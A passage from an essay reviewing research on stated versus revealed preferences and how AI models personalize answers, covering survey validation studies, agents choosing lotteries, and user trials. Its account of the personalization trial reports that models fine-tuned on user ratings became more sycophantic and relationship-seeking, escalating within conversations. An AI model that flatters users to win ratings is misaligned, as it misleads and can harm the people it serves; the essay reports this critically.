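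According to Murphy and colleagues, the size of the sum has the most effect on the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. In their simplest model, people who say $7 would pay about $4, a ratio of 1.8, while people who say $27 would pay about $10, a ratio of 2.6. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found a larger gap for more valuable products.

The meta-analyses disagree about other influences. Murphy and colleagues found more exaggeration in studies of students, but nearly all of those studies took place in group settings, which might have been the cause. Penn and Hu found students no less reliable than anyone else. List and Gallet found a smaller gap for private goods than for public ones, a result that appeared in only some of Murphy and colleagues' models. Choice formats seemed to reduce exaggeration in both Murphy and colleagues' data and Penn and Hu's, whereas Schmidt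 and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, such as conjoint tasks, produce more exaggeration than a direct question. The comparisons differ somewhat, because Murphy and colleagues grouped conjoint tasks with referendums and yes-or-no questions. Still, it isn't safe to assume that a conjoint task eliminates exaggeration.

Researchers have several ways to reduce this gap. One, known as "cheap talk," is to warn respondents that people tend to exaggerate and ask them not to, which reduced the gap by 41% in Penn and Hu's data. Stressing that honest answers matter reduced it by 95%, and asking people how certain they were reduced it by 99%. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019) found that warnings work better when people exaggerate more to begin with, which may explain why some experiments found no effect.

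A system that spends a user's money needs to know how much they would actually pay. If a user tells a shopping agent that they'd pay up to $300 for a coat, it should perhaps check with them before spending $290. But much of what an assistant does depends only on which option a person prefers, and exaggerating the amounts need not change that. Someone who would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a mug still ranks the lamp higher after doubling both figures. The ranking goes wrong only if people exaggerate some things more than others, so it helps to look at studies that test the reasons behind choices as well as the amounts.

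### Stated choices checked against real decisions

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on immigrants' individual citizenship applications. Voters received a leaflet briefly describing each applicant and then voted by secret ballot. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, considered these referendums close to a conjoint experiment with real consequences, because they had the same information about the applicants as the voters did.

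In 2014 the researchers surveyed 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities, who judged invented applicants described by seven attributes, including country of origin, education and command of German. Each respondent saw the applicants in one of five formats. The researchers then compared each attribute's effect in the survey with its effect in the real votes, counting only respondents aged 30 or over who said they had taken part in such referendums.

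In the real votes, origin mattered far more than anything else. Voters were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant from Turkey or Yugoslavia than a similar applicant from the Netherlands. The best survey format showed two applicants side by side in a table and asked respondents to accept or reject each one. It reproduced the penalty for origin almost exactly, and its estimates of all 21 effects were off by 2 percentage points on average and 9 at most. This accuracy is impressive because people might be expected to hide their views on this subject, and because the survey came more than ten years after the votes.

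The format most like the leaflet, a short paragraph about a single applicant, did worse and largely missed the penalty for origin. Of the respondents who saw it, 72% accepted every applicant, compared with 56% of those who saw the side-by-side table. Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that comparing two people made respondents think harder, while many of those who saw one at a time just kept clicking yes.

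Even the best format underestimated rejections, predicting that voters would reject 21% of the applicants when they had rejected 37%. When the researchers gave a similar survey to students and staff at a university in Zurich, who answered sincerely but were not representative of the voters, its estimates were off by 7 points on average and showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants.

A study of German employers had very different results. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 invented applications to firms that were advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later they invited the same firms to judge nearly identical profiles in a survey, and 480 did. A Turkish name lowered the chance of an interview or assessment by 7 percentage points in the firms' actual responses to applications but made no difference in the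 survey.

Embarrassment, the obvious explanation, doesn't fully explain the survey's errors. The survey was also wrong on a less sensitive question: employers marked down applicants who had dropped out of college by 5 points, while in reality those applicants did 2.8 points better than others, a difference small enough to be chance. The survey also predicted no better among employers who scored low on a scale of giving socially desirable answers or who took longer over the profiles.

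The German survey failed the prediction test, but the endorsement test is harder to score. A recruiter hurrying through applications may favor familiar names without noticing, and be dismayed to find out. Her survey answer is closer than her record to what she would stand by, and software trained on the record would repeat what she regrets. Another recruiter may favor those names knowingly and have told the researchers what he thought they wanted to hear, yet his data would look the same as hers.

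Both studies measure averages over many people. The Swiss ballots were secret, so nobody can check a citizen's survey answers against that citizen's votes, and each German firm received only one real application. A personalized system has to predict individuals' behavior, which is much harder.

### When an answer has consequences

Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, reject the term "hypothetical bias" because it covers questions that give people different reasons for answering as they do. They call a question *consequential* if respondents think their answers might influence a decision they care about. If a question is inconsequential, every answer leaves the respondent equally well off, so economic theory can't be used to predict which answer they will give. Many of the experiments behind the meta-analyses asked inconsequential questions,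 and Carson and Groves consider those experiments irrelevant to a survey that a government might act on.

People can benefit from exaggerating even when a survey question is consequential. If a company asks whether you would buy a new folding bicycle for $500, a yes makes it more likely that the bicycle will go on sale, and you can still decide not to buy it. Anyone who wants the option therefore benefits from saying yes. Charities have the same problem. Expressing enthusiasm in a survey may help start a fundraising drive, but each supporter is then tempted to leave the giving to others. Because the survey overstates what the cause is worth to people and the donations understate it, the gap between them doesn't measure the error in either.

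With other questions, people do best by answering truthfully. Suppose a town proposes a park that would cost every household $40 in tax. If the park is worth $60 to you, you should vote yes, because you gain $20 if your vote decides the outcome. If it is worth $25, you should vote no, because a deciding yes vote would lose you $15. Voting truthfully is best as long as everyone has to pay if the proposal passes and the vote doesn't affect any other offer.

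Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004) argue in *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits* that even a non-binding vote gives people a reason to be truthful, unless there is no chance that the council will follow the result. They tested this at a sports-card show in Tucson, where groups of visitors voted on whether every member would buy a ticket stub from the game in which Cal Ripken Jr. broke baseball's record for consecutive games played. The researchers varied the chance that the vote would count, and gave some groups a second way of getting the stub that depended on how they voted. The results agreed with the theory.

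Supporting evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. A 1996 meta-analysis by Carson and three co-authors found a correlation of 0.89 between values from surveys and values inferred from behavior, such as what people spend on traveling to a place. The survey values were, if anything, slightly lower.

The theory is less able to explain why people so often overstate what they would pay when they have no reason to err in either direction. Murphy and colleagues cite a review in which 34 of 39 comparisons showed overstatement. In Penn and Hu's data, asking respondents how certain they were nearly eliminated the overstatement, even though it gave them no new reason to tell the truth. So some of the exaggeration probably comes from people who haven't thought much about the question and say yes to be agreeable. Carson and Groves warn that anything that lowers the stated amounts tends to look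 like a successful remedy. For example, respondents who hear that other people exaggerate may conclude that something is wrong with the product and lower their answers for that reason.

By this standard, the note the nurse typed into her assistant's settings is about as consequential as a statement can be, because it changes the answers she gets. She has little reason to distort it, since nobody else pays for those answers. But she could still describe herself inaccurately, even if she is completely sincere.

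### Instructions against choices for an AI agent

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) studied this difficulty with an experiment that gave participants a financial reason to describe themselves well. They recruited American adults online and asked each to choose between two lotteries 13 times. The screen showed each lottery's average payment, how much the payments varied, the lowest and highest payment, and the chance of the highest. With those choices still in view, participants wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them among similar lotteries, spending at least a minute on this screen. They also decided whether an agent acting for them should get their instructions or their past choices. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves.

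Each participant received $5 plus the winnings from one lottery, picked at random from the participant's new choices or from those an agent had made, so poor instructions could cost the participant money. The researchers excluded six people whose instructions were useless (one had written "select A") and 23 who had pasted text in, which left 267.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Ellis and Huang scored each one by how many of the person's 13 new choices it matched:

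| What the agent received | Share of new choices matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 past choices | 73% |
| The 13 past choices | 74% |

The difference between choices and instructions is statistically reliable but small. The agent with the past choices matched the person's choice in 9.6 of 13 lotteries on average, and the agent with the instructions matched 9.2. An agent with no information about the person matched about 8.5, so the instructions gave about two-thirds as much improvement as the choices. There may not be much more to gain from the choices, since a standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, matched 75%, compared with 74% for the agent that had the past choices.

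The agent did as well with two past choices as with all of the person's written instructions, provided both choices came from harder pairs, which were more informative. When both came from easy pairs, in which one lottery was plainly better or paid much more on average, the agent reached only 68%.

Ellis and Huang think people wrote poor instructions because they find it hard to put their preferences into words. Their main evidence is the instructions Claude wrote after seeing the same choices and directions as the participants. An agent that followed Claude's instructions did about as well as one that had the choices themselves. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants'. The participants used "highest" and "chance" far more often than Claude, which favored "expected" and "value."

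This shows that a page of text can hold nearly all the useful information in 13 choices. It is weaker evidence that people know their preferences but can't express them, because Claude was summarizing people's behavior and could not introspect on their preferences. The model that inferred value profiles from ratings for Sorensen and colleagues was also summarizing behavior. Participants whose instructions resembled Claude's had a slightly smaller gap between their two agents, but the resemblance accounted for only about 1% of the variation in that gap.

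The results also varied widely between people. Past choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, while the two tied for 27%. The gap was smaller among people who were more patient or more comfortable with AI. It was larger among those whose choices showed the Allais paradox, a well-known inconsistency in how people choose between gambles.

Suppose you can have $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $40. Many people take the $30. Now divide both chances by four, so that you choose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40, and many of the same people go for the $40. According to expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, they shouldn't switch. If $u$ is the value a person puts on each prize, and winning nothing counts as zero, then

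$$u(30) > 0.8\,u(40) \quad\text{implies}\quad 0.25\,u(30) > 0.2\,u(40).$$

The study used six of the 13 pairs to test for this kind of reversal and a related one, and each participant could show up to four. Among people who showed none, instructions did about as well as choices. Each reversal lowered the match rate by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with the instructions and by 2.6 points for the agent with the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who reverse have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. They may also not have noticed that they switch, in which case they could not have included it in the instructions. If they did notice, they might not want an agent to keep switching for them.

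Participants were poor judges of which agent would serve them better. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that matched more of their choices, which is not distinguishable from chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well, but their expectations were inaccurate. Those who chose the instructions expected them to do better, but the instructions did worse on average. Those who chose the record were right that it would do better but greatly overestimated the difference. A settings page that asks users whether the assistant should follow their notes or learn from their behavior may therefore get confident answers that are no more accurate than guesses.

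The main results held up when Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4. The two models differed when they had both a person's instructions and their history, and these pointed to different lotteries, which happened about a quarter of the time. Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. A company that gives a model both a user's instructions and history has therefore taken a position on which should take priority, even if nobody there discussed it.

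### What the match rate rewards

All these percentages measure agreement with what a person later chose, which favors past choices in two ways. The new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, and some were the same lottery with the stakes multiplied by ten, so the agent given the past choices had in effect seen a sample of the test. More seriously, an agent scores higher by predicting a person's consistent mistakes, as in the survey studies.

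Participants earned money from what the agents picked, so they had a reason to write instructions that would choose better than they did. Suppose someone sees from her 13 choices that she took the safe option whenever she got nervous, and writes, "Always take the higher average payment." In the second round she sometimes gets nervous and takes the safe option again. Each time, an agent that follows her instruction loses a point, and an agent that learned the habit from her earlier choices gains one. If she would stand by her instruction, the score penalizes the agent that did what she wanted.

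The easy pairs are less open to this objection. On those, the agent with the record matched 99% of choices and the agent with the instructions matched 95%. Few people would defend taking a lottery that is plainly worse, so the instructions were likely vague or badly worded when the agent using them missed on such a pair. This suggests that people's descriptions of themselves do have faults, but only two of the 13 pairs were easy. For the other 11, the experiment can't separate a bad description from a good resolution. Ellis and Huang note that a person's true preference may be unclear when impatience or the wish to look good makes their choices differ from their statements.

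### From lotteries to advice

Lotteries are an unusually favorable case for learning from choices. Only money and probability vary, and a model with a single number for the person's risk aversion does as well as anything else Ellis and Huang report. That is why an agent can learn so much from two choices. By contrast, the nurse's decision involves her parents, patients, weekends and rent, and she has no record of deciding on a dozen similar job offers in under a minute each.

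Values may also be easier to put into words than attitudes to risk. Hardly anyone knows how much extra money they would want for giving up a guaranteed $30, but the nurse can easily explain that she wants to live near her parents. However, people have reasons to present their values in a good light, as some of the German recruiters may have done, and little reason to hide a preference for a safe lottery. These differences have opposite effects, so the three-point lead that choices had over instructions could grow, vanish or reverse in conversations about how to live.

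Real choices about life are hard to interpret too. Economists often infer the value of a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, as Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues note in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026). But the workers who take such jobs aren't typical, the jobs differ in other ways, and few people are good at weighing a tiny change in the risk of death. The researchers conclude that behavior is not automatically a better guide here than what people say.

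Abdel Haq and colleagues used a stated-choice task. About 3,000 Americans read pairs of life stories and picked the life they would prefer for themselves. Each story was several paragraphs long and covered a whole life, from career to cause of death. The stories varied at random in income, age at death and hardship at work, among other things. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs, and its choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did. They estimate that the model identified the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs.

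These are preferences of Americans in general, and the researchers say their evidence can't establish whether a model could do the same for a particular person. Nobody can check the answers against behavior either, because people don't get to choose a whole life. The result is still a demanding baseline for judging how much any information about the nurse adds.

An assistant could also use this method instead of relying on her six-month-old note or her evenings on the listings site. It could show her two invented job offers side by side, one with better pay and one closer to her parents, and ask which she would take and why. The Swiss study suggests that people pay more attention when they compare two concrete cases than when they judge one at a time. Her answer would still be a stated preference, but it would be about the trade-off she faces, and she could take as long as she liked to answer.

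## Trials of language models adapted to individual users

A model can have accurate information about someone and still answer them poorly, so the only way to find out whether people prefer an assistant adapted to them is to let them try one. Kirk and colleagues had 530 of the people whose ratings make up PRISM return to compare four language models, two of which used information about them. The participants were born in 52 countries and lived in 32, though nearly half lived in Britain or the United States.

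### Four models compared blind

Each participant discussed four subjects: anything they liked, something tied to their values, something controversial, and their emotional well-being. For each subject they wrote an opening message, saw all four replies side by side under labels such as "Model A," and picked a favorite. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them. These were the models:

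- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already fine-tuned on other people's preferences.
- The prompted model read either the participant's demographics alone or the demographics plus GPT-4o's profile. Each kind of prompt went to the small Llama for some participants and to a version with 70 billion weights instead of 8 billion for others.
- The pooled model was the small Llama after further training on everyone's PRISM ratings.
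- The individual model learned from the same ratings, but also had ten learned vectors for each participant.

Comparing the individual model with the pooled one shows what a person's own ratings add.

### Training on one person's comparisons

The individual model's training extends direct preference optimization. For one of user $u$'s comparisons, let $m(u)$ be the quantity that DPO raises, which is how far the model has moved toward the preferred answer since training began, now calculated with that user's vectors in place. Averaged over all the comparisons, training maximizes

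$$\alpha \log \sigma\big(\beta\, m(u)\big) + (1-\alpha) \log \sigma\big(\beta\, m(u_0)\big).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 when its input is 0, 0.88 when it is 2 and 0.98 when it is 4, so the reward for moving further in the same direction keeps shrinking. The number $\beta$ controls how far the model departs from the original. The second term repeats the calculation for $u_0$, a generic user whose vectors the model uses for new users, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

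Suppose the nurse likes to read the drawbacks first, while most raters want the benefits first. Each of her comparisons shifts both her own vectors and the generic ones toward drawbacks. Everyone else's comparisons shift the generic vectors back, so her own vectors end up holding most of what is unusual about her.

The separation isn't complete, because training also changes the weights that all users share. Each person's vectors are a weighted mixture of vectors from one common bank, so the model can use what it learned from people with similar tastes. This sharing is necessary because PRISM contains only about 46 ratings per person.

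### What the individual's own ratings added

| Model | Chosen as favorite first reply | Odds of ranking first after the conversation, relative to generic | Rating relative to generic (0–100 scale) | Weekly bid relative to generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | 1.7 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.6 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.8 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

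The bids were for a weekly subscription, under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak rules, although nobody actually received one.

Both fine-tuned models clearly beat the generic one, but about three-quarters of the gain in ratings came from training on everyone's data. Adding the person's own ratings to the training data raised the score by another 1.5 points out of 100. That difference is statistically significant on the rating scale, borderline in the first choices and bids, and indistinguishable from chance in the top rankings. Kirk and colleagues estimate from the full rankings that the individual model would beat the pooled one in 51% of direct comparisons.

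Pooling the ratings of people who want contradictory things did not make the model worse for them, although the researchers had expected that it might. This suggests that people's preferences about answers overlap a great deal. The pooled model can also adapt to users indirectly, by learning what people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like. Someone who returns to the same subjects after two years may already get suitable answers that way. The small gain also fits Sorensen and colleagues' finding that a person's past ratings hardly improved predictions of their PRISM ratings.

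Participants were poor at detecting which models had information about them. They rated the pooled model, which had no information about them, 5.5 points more likely than the generic one to be personalized to their preferences, and the prompted model, which did have information, 3.9 points less likely. In 79% of the first choices, the reply that people liked most was also the one that felt most personal. A company that asks users whether its assistant seems to know them may therefore be measuring mostly whether they liked the answer.

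### Length and flattery

The fine-tuned models' first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being the favorite. Based on length alone, the fine-tuned models would have about 1.25 times the generic model's odds, and the prompted model 0.82 times. The observed odds ratios relative to the generic model were 1.46 for the individual model, 1.31 for the pooled model and 0.80 for the prompted one. Length could therefore explain nearly all of the prompted model's disadvantage and most of the pooled model's advantage.

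When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for answer length, the individual model kept a significant lead over the generic one in first choices, rankings and ratings, while the pooled model's lead shrank more. A person's own ratings may therefore reflect more than a taste for long answers. The adjustment can also understate a model's lead, since some answers are longer because they include more of what the person asked for.

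Fine-tuning also changed the character of the answers. GPT-5.4 scored the conversations on several traits from 1 to 10. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on "relationship-seeking" (acting like a friend rather than a tool), and 0.46 higher on specificity. With length held constant, each additional point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking.

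Multiplying these numbers attributes roughly 2.2 points of the fine-tuned models' gain in ratings to specificity, 1.1 to sycophancy and 0.7 to relationship-seeking. If the associations are causal, nearly half of the gain through these three traits came from sycophancy and relationship-seeking. Sycophancy also tended to escalate within a conversation. More of it from the model predicted more agreement and praise in the user's next message, which in turn predicted more sycophancy from the model. Since sycophancy can harm the people who enjoy it, a higher rating doesn't always mean a better answer.

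### Demographics or a profile in the prompt

Kirk and colleagues mostly report the prompted versions together because they found little difference between them. But a footnote gives mean ratings of 52 for the demographic prompt and 59 for the profile summary. That gap would be larger than the individual model's lead over the generic one, and would suggest that a summary of someone's ratings and stated preferences is much more useful than their age, gender and job.

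A regression in the supplement contradicts this. With model size held constant, the demographic prompt scored only 0.9 points lower than the summary prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. The large difference is between the two Llama sizes. In conversations without technical errors, the summary prompt averaged about 58 on the small model and 52 on the large one, while the demographic prompt averaged 57 and 51. The footnote's figures look much more like averages for the two model sizes than for the two prompts, so they may be mislabeled. The first choices and rankings also show no reliable difference between the prompts.

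Separating the results by model size also changes the case against prompting. The generic model, the small Llama, averaged about 59 in conversations without errors, so either prompt lowered its rating by less than two points. The large version accounted for most of the prompted model's low rating. Nobody tested that version without a description of the user, so the trial can't show whether the description or the model itself caused the low rating.

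The finding that neither prompt helped does hold up. A profile based on a person's own words and dozens of their ratings had no measurable benefit, at least with these models. Kirk and colleagues caution that they used open models and hadn't optimized the prompts, and that prompting probably works better with the most capable commercial systems.

### What people wrote, judged and did

In 2023, before rating anything, every participant wrote a few sentences describing how an AI model should behave. At the end of the new experiment, they reread their descriptions, and 92% agreed or strongly agreed that the text still represented their preferences. Meanwhile, the share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%.

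This comes closer to the endorsement test than most of the evidence so far, because people reconsidered their own words after two years of experience. But the test is easy to pass, since few people would disown a request for honest, unbiased answers, and agreeing takes less effort than objecting. When Kirk and colleagues invited them to edit the text, 47% made changes, usually small ones. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalized guidance, which rose from 42% of participants to 50%.

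Honesty, accuracy and impartiality came up repeatedly in people's descriptions, yet training on their ratings made the models more sycophantic. A system that followed the descriptions would have tried to remove the sycophancy that the ratings rewarded.

Behavior agreed poorly with both the ratings and the rankings. The researchers recorded which model each participant wrote to first after reading the opening replies, and how much they wrote to each. The best model according to these measures matched the one from the person's explicit judgments only about 30% to 39% of the time, against 25% by chance. Ratings and bids agreed 72% of the time.

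The experiment may have made behavior less informative than it would be in ordinary use. Participants had to talk with every model, and people sometimes type more to a model because it has misunderstood them. Participants' explicit judgments were not fully consistent either. They gave their top-ranked model the highest rating in only 69% of trials, although they made the two judgments within minutes of each other. This inconsistency limits how accurately any information about a person could predict their judgments.

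GPT-4o fell well short of that limit when it judged conversations in the participants' place, identifying the favorite 40% of the time. The researchers gave it each person's demographics, description of an ideal AI model and self-written account of their values, along with the person's four conversations on a subject. This is a rare test of whether stated values predict ratings of an assistant, but it has no control condition, so GPT-4o might have done as well without the personal information by picking the more specific answers. It also ranked the first conversation it read as the best 34% of the time and the last one only 15% of the time.

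Averaged over everyone, GPT-4o's rankings were close to the real ones, except that the two fine-tuned models swapped places. Many researchers test personalization on simulated users because it is cheap. This result suggests that such tests can show which method is better on average but still get most individuals' favorites wrong, which matters because personalization is meant to serve individuals.

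### Which methods people accept

Participants also rated six ways of personalizing an AI model on usefulness, their own comfort, and how much control they would keep. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating was 76 for following instructions the user had written and 73 for learning from the user's ratings. It was 64 for chat history, 61 for demographics, 50 for psychological characteristics such as mood, and 36 for a camera that tracks facial expressions or eye movements.

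Kirk and colleagues call the first two methods active, because the user deliberately supplies the information, and the other four passive. The active methods average 74 and the passive ones 53. Much of that gap comes from the camera and the psychological profile, since chat history and demographics alone average 62. People saw why learning from their chat history could be useful, but felt it gave them less control.

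These answers matter for the question of authority because they show which kinds of information people are willing to let a system act on, but they are a poor guide to what works. People found written instructions the most acceptable method, yet the summary prompt based on their written descriptions did not improve their ratings.

### Aiming each answer at a few values

One possible reason is that most of a profile is irrelevant to any particular question. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, by Rashon Poole and Farnaz Jahanbakhsh, deals with this by choosing a few relevant values each time. The profiles came from 959 Americans who answered a standard questionnaire of 57 items. Each item describes a person, and respondents say how similar they are to that person. A respondent's score $u_v$ for a value $v$ is positive if that value matters more to them than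 their values do on average, and negative if it matters less.

When a question arrives, a language model gives each of the 19 values a relevance $r_v$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then multiplies the two numbers,

$$s_v = u_v \cdot r_v,$$

and makes the two highest-scoring values its targets. It can also list up to two relevant values with negative scores as low priorities. For the nurse's job offer, with invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

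| Value | Her score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for people close to her | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Freedom to choose her own actions | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Personal security | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Wealth | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Protecting nature | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |

The system would emphasize caring and freedom and treat wealth as a low priority. It would leave out protecting nature, her highest value, because it has nothing to do with the job.

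The simplest way to use the selected values is to put them into the prompt, with definitions and an instruction that the answer should embody them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also tried changing the model itself. Their best method added an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each target value. They trained each adapter on pairs of answers, one that expressed the value and one that didn't.

Language models wrote the test questions as dilemmas, so that two values would conflict. In one, a festival organizer has to choose between a spectacular water-sports show and protecting the recovering seagrass in the bay. Such conflicts also occur in real use, though not often in opening messages. Of 10,000 opening messages from real chatbot conversations, 92 asked for personal advice, and 23 of those involved a conflict between values.

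GPT-4o-mini then rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. The alignment score is the rank correlation between those ratings and the person's questionnaire scores, counting only the values relevant to the dilemma. A score of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. GPT-4o separately judged whether the reasoning supported the advice.

| What the small Llama model had | Alignment score | Logical quality (1–5) |
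|---|---|---|
| No information about the person | 0.131 | 4.0 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 4.0 |
| The full value profile | 0.292 | 3.6 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.8 |
| Selected values in the prompt, plus adapters | 0.522 | 3.4 |

The comparison in this table, in which stated values outperform demographics, is circular because the questionnaire supplies both the instructions and the standard for judging whether the model followed them. If the nurse's answers put caring first, the system tells the model to emphasize caring and gets credit when another model finds caring in the response, even if she thinks the advice is terrible.

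Demographics can score well here only to the extent that they predict questionnaire answers. The demographic prompt was also less demanding, since it told the model to tailor its framing, examples and practical advice to the person but not to give an answer that embodied the values such a person would be likely to hold. The near tie between giving the model demographics and giving it no information therefore doesn't show that demographics are unrelated to values.

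Poole and Jahanbakhsh state that they aim to make answers reflect a profile, not to predict users' choices. Testing the questionnaire as a signal would require a different standard, such as which advice each respondent would still want to follow a week later.

The comparisons among the value methods are more informative because all of them use the same questionnaire. Selecting values scored 0.08 higher than supplying the whole profile. Much of that advantage seems to come from the list of low priorities. On a subset of the data, removing the list lowered the score from 0.363 to 0.295, which is about the full profile's score. A model may do better if it knows that money matters little to the nurse as well as that family matters a lot. All the methods worked less well for people who put power, status or wealth first, perhaps because the model's earlier training made it cautious and prosocial.

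A small check with human readers suggests that the effects are smaller than the scores imply. Fifty-one participants rated, from 1 to 6, how strongly answers expressed particular values. The target values averaged 4.44 in generic answers and 4.62 in answers written with the selected values in the prompt. A user might never notice the reported difference of 0.19 points. The check did not include the adapters, so it can't show how noticeable the best method's effect would be.

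The researchers told participants to ignore how important the values were to them and whether they agreed with the advice. That was the right way to check GPT-4o-mini's ratings, but it means the study did not measure what users thought of the advice. The researchers could have asked participants whether the advice suited them, since they had filled in the questionnaire themselves.

### Five days of relationship advice

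Adapted answers might also become more or less valuable to people as they keep using them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people through five consecutive days of conversations about their relationships. Each day's session lasted 15 to 20 minutes and covered one subject, such as setting boundaries or planning a difficult conversation.

The Google DeepMind researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three assistants. The first kept no information between sessions. The second had a description of the user that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a long survey about demographics, personality, recent life events, politics, values and goals. The third had a running summary of earlier conversations. Since the survey mixed demographics with stated values, the trial can't separate their effects.

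On a seven-point scale, participants rated the survey-based assistant 0.94 points more personalized than the one with no information, and the memory-based assistant 0.80 points more. But personalization had little effect on how good they thought the assistant was. Ratings of usefulness, competence and closeness rose over the five days at about the same rate in every group. Akbulut and colleagues designed the trial to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations. The gain from individual ratings in PRISM-X was about 0.07, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit of that size.

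On the first day, participants with personalized assistants were less willing than the control group to act on the advice, by 0.34 points in the memory group and 0.39 in the survey group. The researchers suggest that people may find it presumptuous when an assistant they have just met seems to know them. However, the memory-based assistant had nothing to remember on the first day. Both personalized assistants had instructions on how to personalize, and the researchers acknowledge that these may explain the difference. The survey group's willingness then rose faster than the control group's and closed part of the gap.

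The number of feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts in users' messages rose over time in every group, but fastest in the memory group. Members of that group didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than other participants did, so people may disclose more to an assistant with a memory without noticing.

After the last session, participants rated how much they agreed that sharing information about themselves had been the right decision, that they regretted it, and that they would do it again. Compared with the control group, regret on a seven-point scale was 0.14 points higher in the survey group and 0.08 points higher in the memory group. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance, although one figure caption says that survey-based personalization "may increase" regret.

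All three statements concern what participants told the assistant rather than its replies. On the fifth day, participants discussed a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone, and they answered the questions about regret at the end of that session. Someone who had just planned to confront a brother could sincerely report no regret and still wish, a week later, that they had ignored the advice.

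## Studies of feeds: clicks, stated wishes and time well spent

Social media companies were ranking posts by predicted behavior years before AI assistants could remember their users. Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that by April 2023 the platform was predicting ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including replying, retweeting and lingering for at least two minutes. Feeds like this are the longest-running test of behavior as a target, because the company predicts from past behavior and judges the predictions by what users do next.

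Twitter's internal experiments found that people spend more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. It is harder to find out whether people want the posts they are shown, because platforms collect few survey answers and few clicks on buttons such as "Do not recommend."

### The 2023 Twitter audit

In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension for Milli and colleagues. The extension recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and hid them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that user followed. Users read both sets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy its author seemed and how it made them feel. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they answered questions about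 its slant and its hostility toward the other side.

The chronological feed is a useful comparison because users chose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in either feed, so any extra anger in the algorithm's feed comes from the ranking. The table gives the algorithm's effects in standard deviations, relative to the chronological feed.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
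|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility toward the author's political opponents | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own opponents | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Overall, users wanted the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones, but they wanted its political tweets less, so the small overall advantage probably came from tweets about other things. A company that looked only at time on the site would have missed users' dissatisfaction with the political tweets.

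Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the algorithm's feed, and the people who wrote and read them were happier. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell mainly because fewer tweets attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. Readers felt no better about their opponents than they did with the algorithm's feed. Stated preferences may therefore favor views the reader already agrees with.

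This may be partly due to the small pool of tweets. The algorithm had selected about half of them, so the pool may not have included civil arguments from the other side for users who would have welcomed them. Many tweets also tied because users could answer only yes, no or indifferent, and the researchers broke ties at random. When they instead favored tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side. It seems a platform could pursue a second goal, such as civility, when choosing among posts a user wants equally.

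The third feed also had an advantage because it used people's answers about the same tweets it ranked, while a real platform would have to predict those answers for posts the user hasn't seen. And people gave quick opinions on "do you want to see tweets like this?" twenty times in a row, so their answers are stated preferences but not necessarily ones they would stand by.

### Later experiments on X and other platforms

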